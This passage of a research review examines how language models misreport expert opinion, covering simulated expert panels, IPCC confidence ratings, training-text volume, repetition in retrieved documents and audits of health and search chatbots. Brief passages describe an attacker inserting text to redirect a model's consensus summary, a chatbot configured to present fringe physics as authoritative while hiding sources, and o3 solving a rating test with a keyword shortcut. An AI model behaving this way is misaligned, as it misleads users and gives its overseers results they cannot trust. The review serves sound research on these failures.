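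The real philosophers answered only 19% of the questions, which weakens the comparison. People tend to skip questions on which they have no firm view, so the remaining answers may be more extreme than a complete set would have been. Most of the questions were also not empirical. But the gap appeared in every model, and training on real answers didn't close it. When Shi and Haupt trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on answers from an earlier survey of philosophers, the connections between its answers to different questions became more realistic, but the spread narrowed further, from a variance of 0.042 to 0.028.

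When a model imitates each expert on a panel, the imitated panel can be too uniform even if each guess is sensible. Suppose you know only that 60 of the 100 breakfast researchers accept the claim, and you must guess how each one voted. Your best guess for each researcher is "accept", which will be right 60 times but will produce a unanimous panel. The less a model knows about the individuals, the more its guesses will cluster around the most common view.

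Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play chief financial officers who had answered a long-running US survey and rate their optimism about the economy from 0 to 100. They compared 6,075 of the model's answers, covering 2002 to 2025, with what the same executives had said in the same quarter. The averages were close, 56.6 for the model and 60.1 for the executives, but the model's answers varied too little. Within a typical quarter, their standard deviation was 12.3, about 25% below the executives' 16.5.

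That 25% is an average of two very different cases. When the prompt included the executive's own earlier answers, the model's spread was 90% of the real one. For first-time respondents, when the model had only facts about the person and the company, it was 26%. The model could reproduce disagreement when it could copy much of it from earlier answers, but it produced very little on its own. A chatbot imitating nutrition researchers would usually have no record of their earlier answers, so the 26% figure is more relevant. But finance chiefs' optimism is as much a mood as an expert judgement, and nutrition researchers may be easier to predict from what they publish.

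Imitation experts can differ from real ones in their average estimate as well as their spread. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used two models to imitate an expert panel and compared their risk estimates with those of cybersecurity experts, who had estimated the chance that someone with an AI system's help could develop working malware. Both models' training data ended before the experts' study was published, so they could not have memorised its results. The largest gap was on one task where the models' estimates were 51% to 61% and the experts' were 30% to 39%. The experts had pointed out that this task looked harder on paper than it was, which the models may have missed. Averaging many imitation experts on that task would have given a precise but misleading number.

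### Guessing how confident scientists are

For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences with confidence ratings from the IPCC's latest reports, removed the ratings and had language models guess whether each rating was low, medium, high or very high.

The early results were modest. On 300 test sentences, GPT-4 was right 47% of the time after seeing four examples, compared with 36% for three college-educated people who weren't climate specialists and 25% expected from random guessing. The models did about twice as well at telling the levels apart in the one report that came out before GPT-3.5's training data ended, which suggests that they were partly relying on memorized text.

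Two years later, the same researchers, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, repeated the test with newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) and reported a marked improvement on GPT-3.5's score of 39.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before answering, scored 48.7%. But GPT-4 had already scored 47% in the first test when given examples, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, scored 44.0%. With 300 sentences, each score has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the test can't reliably separate these three models.

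The title refers to the results of letting Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, reason for longer. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with more and 41.7% at the maximum. The fall from 45.0% to 35.7% is probably too large to be chance, but the earlier rise and later recovery could be, and it is hard to see why moderate reasoning should hurt more than a great deal of it. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that longer reasoning didn't help.

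Lacombe and colleagues also found that most models overstate confidence, especially for findings rated "low" or "medium". This is partly because "low" was the lowest option, so every mistake on a low-confidence finding had to be an overstatement. Every mistake on a "very high" finding likewise had to be an understatement. The average error over all findings is more informative, and by that measure Gemini 2.5 Pro was too confident by 0.07 levels and Llama 3 70B by 0.44.

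OpenAI's o3 model, given all 300 sentences in the test at once, wrote a short program that assigned each rating based on words in the sentence, such as "high" for "very likely" and "low" for "unlikely". The program was right 40.7% of the time. The IPCC's wording partly reveals the rating, so a score in the forties is weak evidence that a model knows what climate scientists think.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3% when it could search the web first. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models are limited more by access to evidence than by the ability to reason about it. A simpler explanation is that the model could have found the ratings through its searches. The test sentences came from public reports that give the rating in brackets at the end of the same sentence, and the paper describes no check for whether searches returned them.

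If a model finds the IPCC's own rating and quotes it, it serves the user well by reporting the rating accurately. But in that case the 89.3% shows how well the model can look up a published judgement. No assessment covers most of what people ask about diet, so a model answering those questions would have no rating to look up.

Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, came closer to testing whether models can weigh evidence. Lu took 612 conclusions from the same IPCC reports, along with the several paragraphs of evidence that preceded each one. Models read both and chose low, medium or high confidence for the conclusion. In a comparison run, they saw only the conclusion and the name of its section.

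| Model | With the evidence | Without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |
| Always answering "high" | 55% | 55% |

Every model scored higher with the evidence, which memory alone would not explain. But about 55% of the conclusions were rated "high", so always answering "high" would score about 55%. Lu describes the scores of 57% and 58% without evidence as substantially above that, but with 612 examples a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini spread their guesses across the three levels, which takes more knowledge than always answering "high". With the evidence, the best models scored about ten points above that baseline.

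Lu notes that the evidence paragraphs were experts' summaries of the research. A careful reader could guess the rating from phrases in them such as "some studies find". The models were therefore judging how scientists had described the evidence, which is easier than judging the studies.

Even a model that guessed every rating correctly would not have shown that it knew how scientists divide, because the ratings don't record that.

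### Asking what share of experts agree

Few tests seem to ask a model to estimate the percentages in a survey of scholars or scientists and then score its estimates against the results. The closest match comes from computer security. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys of people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. An organisation called SANS runs these surveys nearly every year. The researchers described each year's respondents to seven models and asked each model to answer as the whole group, giving a percentage for every answer to every question.

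The models' figures matched the real percentages poorly in all eight surveys between 2017 and 2025. Each model gave much the same figures every time the researchers repeated a question, so the errors weren't random. The models also failed to follow changes in the real answers from year to year. They did no better on surveys from before their training data ended than on later ones, which suggests that they hadn't memorised the results.

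A model that gives stable, confident and wrong percentages is worse for a user than one whose figures vary, because asking again won't reveal the error. But the study is a harsh test of the standard, since many of its questions are about people's employers, such as which tools they use, how many staff they have and how they handle alerts. Far less has been written about these facts than about what economists think of tariffs. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and two small versions of Llama, and the researchers turned off web search.

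In a smaller test, the same researchers had models reproduce a survey of 20 security workers. On a measure that compares the overall shape of two sets of percentages, the models looked close to the real answers. On another that heavily penalises errors on rare answers, most looked far off, because they gave too much weight to options that hardly anyone had chosen. Someone relying on such an answer would identify the majority view correctly but overestimate the size of the fringe. This is a mild form of false balance, and the opposite of the earlier error, in which the imitation philosophers agreed too much.

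More work of this kind has been done on public opinion than on expert opinion. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked a language model directly to predict how Americans would divide on political questions and checked the predictions against a large national survey. Fewer people now answer surveys, so polling firms have a commercial reason to want such a tool. Large polls of the public are also easy to find, unlike large polls of nutrition researchers.

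Economics is an exception, because the Clark Center has already recorded its panel's answers to hundreds of questions. Researchers could ask the models that Gürdal and Torul tested to estimate what percentage of the panel chose each answer, instead of asking for the models' own votes. Comparing the two results would show whether a model that votes "agree" can also report that a third of economists disagree, and whether models that are too confident in their own votes describe the profession as more united than it is.

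## How the volume of text shapes a model's picture of expert opinion

Suppose that 95 of 100 experts hold view A and five hold view B. A language model's training data includes one text on the question by each of the 95. The other five are also campaigners, and the data includes 40 texts by each of them. View B then accounts for 200 of the 295 texts, or 68%, although only 5% of the experts hold it. The model learns from the texts, so it could badly misjudge how the experts divide even if nobody has lied.

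### Why training rewards matching the proportions

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. This penalty, called the loss, is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that all 295 texts ask the question in the same words and then answer either "A" or "B". If a share s of the texts answer "B", and the model gives "B" a probability of q, the average loss is:

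average loss = −[s × ln(q) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − q)]

The slope of this curve is zero when s ÷ q = (1 − s) ÷ (1 − q), which happens only when q = s. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability for B equals B's share of the texts.

| Probability the model gives B | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 5% (B's share of the experts) | 2.05 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 68% (B's share of the texts) | 0.63 |
| 99% | 1.49 |

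The model that matches the experts has by far the highest loss in the table, and further training would push it towards 68%. The loss depends on which word came next, not on who wrote the text or how many other texts the same person wrote.

Writers phrase the same question in thousands of ways, and the argument applies to each context separately. A model can learn that journal articles mostly say A and campaign websites mostly say B, and continue each kind of text to match. But a question typed into a chatbot probably looks more like a website's FAQ than a journal abstract, so the websites may have more influence on the answer.

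Because chatbots tend to give the same answer almost every time, a model that assigns B a 68% probability can answer "B" to nearly every user, although only 5% of experts hold that view.

### How much more an expert's text would have to count

The example assumes that every text counts equally. Developers could change that by including journal articles several times in the training data, or a model might learn to rely on some kinds of text more than others. The odds in favour of A are then:

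odds for A = (experts for A ÷ experts for B) × (texts per A expert ÷ texts per B expert) × (weight of an A text ÷ weight of a B text)

With equal weights, the odds of A to B are 19 × 1/40 × 1, or 0.475, which gives A a share of 32%. If each A text counts five times as much as a B text, the odds rise to 2.375 and A's share to 70%. The model then favours the majority view but still understates its support among experts, which is 95%. To recover the true figure, an A text would have to count 40 times as much as a B text, because a B expert writes 40 times as often. A developer would need to know that ratio for every disputed question.

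Removing duplicates, a common step in preparing training data, catches copies of a page but not 40 differently worded articles by the same person.

Volume can also make experts look more united than they are. Suppose the 60 supporters on the invented breakfast panel each wrote four texts, the 15 opponents each wrote one, and the 25 unsure researchers wrote none. Then 94% of the texts would support the claim. People seldom write an article to say they have no firm view, so training text probably underrepresents unsure experts the most.

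The effect should be largest on obscure questions. One prolific website can change the share of texts on each side when there are 295 texts on a question, but not when there are millions, as there are on climate change.

### Arguing a claim and reporting who holds it

All 295 texts in the example argue for a view. Other texts report how expert opinion is divided, as in "a survey found that 95 of 100 experts accept A". One such sentence gives more information about expert opinion than all the arguments together, but it adds only one to the count of texts for A.

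If a user asks whether A is true, the model's answer will depend largely on texts that argue about A. If the user asks what share of experts accept A, texts that report surveys become more relevant, and a few of them may be enough. The frequency argument is therefore a more direct reason to doubt a model's own verdict than to doubt its report of expert opinion.

Reports of expert opinion have a volume problem too, though. Merkley found that news stories seldom mention that experts agree. The five campaigners in the example could also write "experts are deeply divided" in each of their 200 texts. If ten other texts gave the survey result, a model would again get the lowest loss after the words "experts are" by matching the campaigners.

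An experiment with coin tosses gives some idea of how differently models can treat a list of results and a summary of them. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models either a list of toss results or a sentence stating the totals, which a perfect reasoner would treat as the same evidence. They then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved, which shows how many tosses the model had counted the earlier evidence as. Depending on the model, 64 tosses counted as between 20 and 53 when listed and between 9 and 151 when summarized. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

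The two forms also affected different outputs. A list of 64 tosses moved the three smallest models' stated estimates of future heads at most a third as much as it should have. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of these models, the same list strongly changed the prediction of the next toss, while a stated rate of heads hardly changed it. When models first wrote down the totals in a reasoning step, 64 tosses in either form had the effect of 58 to 67 tosses.

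Li and colleagues put this evidence in the prompt, so their study is only an analogy for training. If training works similarly, a chatbot trained on 200 texts that argue for B could argue for B itself and still correctly report that 95% of experts reject it. Asking it to state the numbers before giving a verdict might help, as writing down the totals did for the coins.

### Formal and consistent sources

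Models don't treat all text alike, which could weaken the effect of volume. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birthplaces and employers. They wrote one set in newspaper style and the other in the style of social media posts or novels, with five texts for each, and trained LLaMA-2-7B on both. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 61% of tests against social media and 64% against novels, compared with about 50% expected if only the number of texts mattered. It favoured texts with correct spelling over texts with mistakes 60% of the time.

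These advantages were modest and varied with the kind of fact. The model favored the newspaper version over the social media version 78% of the time on birth dates but only 53% on employers. The percentages don't convert directly into a weight per text, but a source favored 61% of the time when both sides have equal amounts of text is unlikely to prevail when the other side has 40 times as much. The model is also several years old, although Li and colleagues found that larger models in another family had a stronger preference for newspaper style.

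They then looked for the source of these preferences. They attached the names of invented newspapers to some texts and made other, unlabelled texts agree with one group of newspapers nine times as often as with the other. When the two groups later disagreed about people whom no other text described, the model favoured the group that the unlabelled texts had usually agreed with. Likewise, the model's preference for newspaper style over novels disappeared when other texts supported both styles equally, and reversed when they mostly supported the novels.

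So a kind of source can gain influence by agreeing with most other text, which means the volume of text still matters. If most writing about diet repeats a popular belief, a model could treat a journal that contradicts it as unreliable. But journals agree with other text on thousands of settled facts, and that might lead the model to give them more weight on disputed questions too. Li and colleagues tested the idea only by further training an existing model on invented biographies, so we don't know which effect is stronger in ordinary pretraining.

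### Scattered mistakes and consistent ones

Another advantage of true answers may be that they fit together. A model that has learned how multiplication works can predict every correct product, but it has to memorise careless mistakes one at a time. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this makes models favour the truth. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability that a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error-generating program could have produced. A model that only matched the proportions in its training data would score 50%.

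When the mistakes were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When every mistake followed one consistent false rule, it did so 49% of the time, so truth had no advantage. Three smaller models showed no preference for the truth even when the mistakes were random, partly because the measure underestimates that preference in small models.

A proportion-matching model would give 59% if each correct text counted about 1.4 times as much as a wrong one. With four different random mistakes for every correct solution, the correct one got 36% instead of the 20% expected from proportion matching, which corresponds to a weight of about 2.3. In the example of the 100 experts, A's texts would need a weight of 2.1 to equal B's and 40 to reproduce the split among the experts. The five campaigners would also be repeating one consistent story 200 times rather than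 making random mistakes.

When the mistakes were consistent, the models favoured the more frequent answer. When 60% of the texts followed the false rule, the models gave its answer the higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, in 90%. The result also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not favour the originals.

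Krestnikov withdrew some claims from an earlier version of the paper because they relied on a misleading test. The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. If half the texts are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten different mistakes, a model that matches these proportions gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each mistake 5%. The correct answer then wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for it. When Krestnikov went from one false rule to two, the score on this test jumped from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share of the probability stayed at 48%. He had taken the jump as evidence that models favour systems of answers that take less information to store. Neither of the two experiments he had built to show this supported the claim when judged by the correct answer's share of the probability.

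The same arithmetic applies to experts. If the 200 dissenting texts were split among five rival theories, with 40 texts each, A would be the most common answer, with 95, and a chatbot that always gave the most likely answer would say A. A united minority that writes a lot is therefore more likely to distort a chatbot's report of expert opinion than a scattered minority of the same size.

In Krestnikov's tests, one consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, lost out slightly to the truth, so his evidence doesn't show that every consistent falsehood goes unfiltered. He has no explanation for this result. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, mistakes that varied in a learnable pattern pushed the correct share to about seven points below 50%, but he can't tell whether the models had moved towards the mistakes or become less sure of the right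 answers. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger. A model can also work out mathematical answers for itself, but it can't work out the effect of skipping breakfast that way, so the advantage of truth is probably smaller on the questions people dispute.

### What post-training does to the proportions

Developers choose the examples and ratings used in post-training, so they could use post-training to correct the proportions that a model learned from pretraining text. Few companies publish their training data, so it is hard to study whether developers do this. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three models whose data are open. They drew large random samples of documents and used language models to classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither.

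In the pretraining data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The researchers had post-training data for only one of the models, OLMo 3. Political documents made up about 2.5% of that data, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining data, but the imbalance was larger, at 6.3 to one in the first post-training stage and 4.5 to one in the second. On each of eight policy issues, the post-training documents leaned the same way as the pretraining documents.

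In this case, post-training data reinforced the lean of the pretraining text. The result comes from one family of models, and the issues, such as migration and welfare, are partly questions of value, on which there is no expert majority for a model to match. A developer who trained a model on surveys of experts might get a very different result.

### Repetition in retrieved documents

A chatbot that searches the web before answering relies on a handful of documents, and a claim repeated among them can outweigh one from a better source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models two small tables that disagreed about a fact, such as an invented person's nationality, and had them choose one answer. They labelled the tables with invented sources, and the models fairly consistently favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then named individuals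 and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

The researchers then set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

- Two different users gave the same answer in separate tables. Every model switched to the users' answer, with an average shift in probability of 34 points.
- One user's table appeared twice. Every model again favoured the repeated answer, and the average shift was 30 points.
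- A single table carried the names of both users. The average shift was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government agency.

By Goldman's standard, a repeated table can add evidence only if it comes from another user. The models' answers, however, depended mostly on how often a table appeared and hardly at all on how many users it came from. People make a related mistake when several articles rely on one source, but here the labels clearly showed that the source was the same.

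Instructing the models to judge the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. It also worked for kinds of source that the training had not included. But they tested only short tables of invented facts, and say they don't know whether the method would work on realistic documents.

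Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used real web pages on 1,635 contested questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. In one test of 200 randomly chosen questions, four models each answered without any documents and then saw up to ten that opposed their answer. Distinct documents changed the answer on 63% to 68% of questions, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single document changed it on 70% to 77%.

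In the largest model, distinct documents changed more answers than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Repetition may not fully explain the paraphrases' advantage. The language models Naphade used as graders rated three-quarters of the web pages as weak evidence, and GPT-4o's paraphrases may have put the case more clearly than the average page did.

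The effect was weaker when the model started with one document on each side. Models then changed their answers less often, and in the largest model distinct documents regained some of their advantage, though paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on smaller models. Naphade suggests deliberately retrieving dissenting documents to counter repetition. When experts divide 95 to 5, however, this could mislead readers, because pairing one page from each side made it less clear to Koehler's readers that a panel of economists was nearly unanimous. A chatbot would also need a record of how many experts each page represents.

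Larger models generally shifted their answers less in response to documents, although size explained less than half of the differences between the ten models that Naphade compared. If a model's answer hardly shifts, it depends more on the model's training text. Asking a chatbot which document most affected its answer is also unlikely to help, since the largest model named the right one on only 26% of questions when Naphade tested this.

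### Expert labels and fringe papers

Giving more weight to experts could help if repetition misleads models, but Tang and Lin (2026) show in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* that labelling a source as an expert is a poor way to do it. They gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt that contained the evidence. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving reasons, and in some cases added that this assistant specialised in the field. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17% of its correct answers when the dissenter was described as a specialist and 10% when it was anonymous.

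Changing an answer is useful if the first answer was wrong. But if 90% of a model's first answers are right, it has nine right answers for every wrong one, so it must be at least nine times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one to keep its accuracy from falling. None of the five models in the main test was selective enough, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points after a specialist disagreed.

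The label itself caused only part of that loss. Compared with anonymous disagreement, it led four of the five models to change more answers, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4. When Tang and Lin had both kinds of assistant give an identical short argument, the label raised the rate of changed answers by four to six points in three models, and by an average of two points in four newer ones.

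An expert label doesn't show how many other experts agree. In the example of the 100 experts, experts wrote all 200 dissenting texts, so a model that gave extra weight to expert writing would give it to those texts too. A page that quotes one well-qualified dissenter could change a chatbot's answer whether half the field shares the dissenter's view or only 5% does.

Whoever sets up a chatbot can also override the influence of both text volume and prestige. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, researchers configured two custom versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-5.1, each with ten papers from viXra, a website for alternative physics. They instructed both versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten for correctness. Almost all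 answers from the customised versions got between 0 and 2, while those from ordinary ChatGPT mostly got between 6 and 10.

Physicists don't know whether a deeper law explains the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, but the customised chatbot answered that one does. Selecting the papers took about ten hours for each topic, and using 15 papers instead of ten made no noticeable difference. The chatbot gave the papers priority because of its instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would favour fringe papers it happened to retrieve.

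An outsider may be able to do something similar without controlling the chatbot. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a dissertation on AI in public deliberation, reports that an attacker can insert text that redirects a consensus statement a model writes from many people's opinions. The effect depends on how those opinions divide and what rhetoric the attacker uses.

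### Comparing text counts with expert numbers

Ceron and colleagues come closest to testing whether models reproduce the proportions of their training text. For each of eight policy issues, they calculated how strongly the training documents leaned for or against the policy. They then sampled 2,160 answers from each model to each of 239 political statements, varying the wording. The correlation between the documents' lean and the model's averaged 0.88 across pairs of models and datasets.

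This strong association is weaker evidence for the frequency argument than it looks. Each correlation rests on eight points, and for one model, Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically reliable. The pretraining datasets also had very similar leanings, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably have matched another model's data almost as well as its own. Correlation also shows only that the leanings of a model and its documents rise and fall together. A model that leaned half as strongly as its documents on every issue would have a perfect correlation of 1 without reproducing their proportions.

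Neither this comparison nor any of the other experiments on training text includes the number of experts who hold each view, so none tests whether a model's answer about how experts divide reflects that number or the number of texts for each view. The claim that text volume distorts what chatbots say about expert opinion is therefore an inference. It is reasonable, given how the loss works and how strongly repetition affected models in controlled tests, but nobody has yet measured the size of the distortion on real disputed questions.

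Researchers could measure this effect using the Clark Center's polls and a model with open training data, such as OLMo 3. Tools for searching such data already exist, and Ceron and colleagues report that others have used one to find documents related to 32 US Supreme Court cases. For each polled statement, the researchers would count the texts that argue for each answer and, separately, the texts that report what economists think. They would then ask the model whether the statement is true and what share of economists agree with it.

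The most informative questions would be those on which the share of experts who accept a statement differs widely from the share of texts that support it. Economists write much of the serious text about economics, so on many questions the two shares will be similar and a model that follows either will look accurate. If 95% of the panel accepted a statement that only 32% of the texts supported, an answer of "about 95%" would show that the model was following the experts, and "about a third" would show that it was following the texts. An answer near 70% would suggest that the model gives expert sources some extra weight, but too little.

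The researchers would need to note which poll results appear in the training data and analyse those questions separately. To show that volume causes the answers, they would also have to vary it, for instance by training copies of a small model on texts that differ only in the number of articles from the dissenting side. Counting texts per expert would be harder, because many web pages are unsigned.

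## What chatbots tell users on disputed questions

A chatbot's answers depend on more than the trained model. The company adds hidden instructions and often a web search, and it can change either overnight. Tests of the model alone may therefore miss what users read, so several teams have audited the finished products. Most audits checked answers against settled science or the evidence, and few had data on how expert opinion was distributed. The audits are better at showing what kinds of mistakes chatbots make than how far chatbots misreport experts.

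### Health questions chosen to provoke mistakes

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and his colleagues put the same 50 questions to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. There were ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts rated the 250 answers. BMJ Open published the audit in April 2026. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), the raters found 124 answers (49.6%) problematic, 75 of them "somewhat" and 49 "highly" so.

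Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026) reports that the researchers scored answers for accuracy and completeness, paying particular attention to whether a chatbot balanced scientific and unscientific claims regardless of the strength of the evidence. An answer could therefore rate badly because it was wrong, left something out or gave a fringe claim equal standing. The 49.6% figure covers all three faults, so it isn't the rate of false balance alone.

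The study's figure doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead ordinary users. The questions resembled common searches, but the researchers designed them to push the chatbots towards misinformation or advice that goes against medical standards, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) calls this approach "adversarial-like". It is a good way to find weaknesses, but people who ask neutral questions probably get better answers. The companies have also replaced the models behind these chatbots since February 2025.

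The differences between topics are more useful, because every chatbot faced the same kind of pressure on each. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. This may be partly because medical bodies write a great deal about vaccines, while people with something to sell write much of what is online about diet and sport. The audit didn't test that explanation. Each topic had only 50 answers, so a share near one half has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the order of the three weakest topics means little.

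Nutrition is also the topic on which two raters are least likely to represent the views of their whole field. "Researchers disagree" could be a fair summary of a dispute about breakfast, though it would be false balance about vaccines and autism. To tell a fair summary from false balance, a rater needs to know how nutrition researchers divide, and for most questions nobody has surveyed them. The chatbots' answers didn't help with this, because they were consistently confident and had few caveats.

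Tiller and his colleagues point out in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* that many people now use chatbots like search engines for everyday health queries. A later comparison of chatbots' advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, found that general-purpose chatbots often omit the authors and dates of their sources and the evidence for particular claims. This matters in nutrition because good advice depends on details such as which foods a country fortifies with vitamins.

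### Summaries that claim more than the study

CIDRAP's headline, that chatbots give poor answers "half the time", omits the audit's date and the fact that its questions were deliberately difficult. Chatbots also overgeneralise when they summarise research. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with summaries written by people, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

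A chatbot can turn a trial's result into a general claim by changing only a few words, as when "breakfast skippers in this trial gained more weight" becomes "breakfast skippers gain more weight." This can also distort its account of expert opinion. If one trial finds weight gain in teenagers and another finds none in pensioners, the results are compatible, but a chatbot that omits the ages will report a contradiction, and a reader may conclude that the researchers disagree.

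### One-sided answers from search tools

A chatbot that searches the web could show users more than one side. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how often nine such tools did so, including ordinary AI search engines and "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly before writing a long report. The study used 168 debate questions based on ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of controversies. Each question leaned one way, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5 classified each statement in the answers as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed.

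The table gives the results for six of the tools in August 2025. The middle column counts one-sided answers worded with the highest level of confidence. The last column gives the share of relevant statements that none of the tool's listed sources supported, on debate questions and on 135 research questions from specialists.

| Tool | One-sided | One-sided and very confident | Statements without support |
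|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

Perplexity's ordinary search mode was one-sided on more than 83% of the debate questions and very confident on over 90%.

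The phrasing of the questions explains some of this. GPT-5's deep research mode argued for banning bottled water when the researchers asked why we should, and against a ban when they asked why we should not. Somebody who asks for reasons to ban bottled water may want only those reasons, and whether to ban it is partly a question of values. One-sided answers are more harmful on empirical questions. A user who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels has assumed an answer to a factual question, and a chatbot that only lists reasons confirms the assumption without reporting what energy researchers think of it.

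The measure also differs from faithful reporting in two ways. A tool that rejected the premise throughout, with no statement in the user's favour, would count as one-sided. One sentence on each side is enough to pass, so "experts are evenly split" would score as well on the breakfast question as the true figures of 60, 25 and 15. Venkit and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. A developer who trained a tool only to improve this score could teach it false balance.

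The figures for unsupported statements are also uncertain. GPT-5 judged whether a source supported a statement, and its judgements correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. The researchers also couldn't retrieve about 15% of the source pages, some of which were behind paywalls, so statements that relied on those pages may have counted as unsupported. An unsupported statement can still be true, but a user who follows the links will often find no support for it.

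Search tools have also made the opposite mistake. For *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein* (2024), Haider asked Microsoft's Copilot about a film that denies human-caused climate change. Copilot described the film as offering "a different perspective on the climate change debate". For other such films and books, it sometimes added that the work had been criticized or that different views exist. The summaries were better when Wikipedia had an article on the title. This may be because promoters and fans write most of the early pages about a new film, so a search returns little else. Haider's checks were informal and are now old, but they show how a tool can cite real sources for every claim and still give a fringe view too much credibility.

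### The same question in a different product

Even an accurate audit of a chatbot may hold only for the version tested. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to rate a statement from 0 to 100, where 100 meant full support by scientific consensus. The statement began with accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives. It then extended them to ethnic groups and claimed that migration erodes an evolutionary advantage, an argument that mainstream evolutionary biologists reject. Every model also rated a standard account of natural selection at 95 to 100 and the claim that children inherit their parents' trained muscles at 0 to 5.

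The researchers collected ratings four times between October 2025 and February 2026, using both the companies' websites and the API, which lets programmers send requests directly to a model. In November, most models on the API rated the statement between 15 and 45. The exceptions were the "Fast" versions of Grok, which power the chatbot most people encounter on the social network X. Two of these rated it 70 and 75, and the variants that reason before answering averaged 50 to 54.

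Grok's website gave more erratic scores. In October, Grok 4 scored the statement anywhere from 10 to 92. Two weeks later it gave 70 to 75 nearly every time, although xAI had announced no change and the same model still averaged about 25 on the API. The only public clue to the cause was a message Elon Musk reposted on 7 November about an update to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. In February, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 on the API but answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs on the website. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros were a malfunction, because the versions of Grok that reasoned first gave moderate scores.

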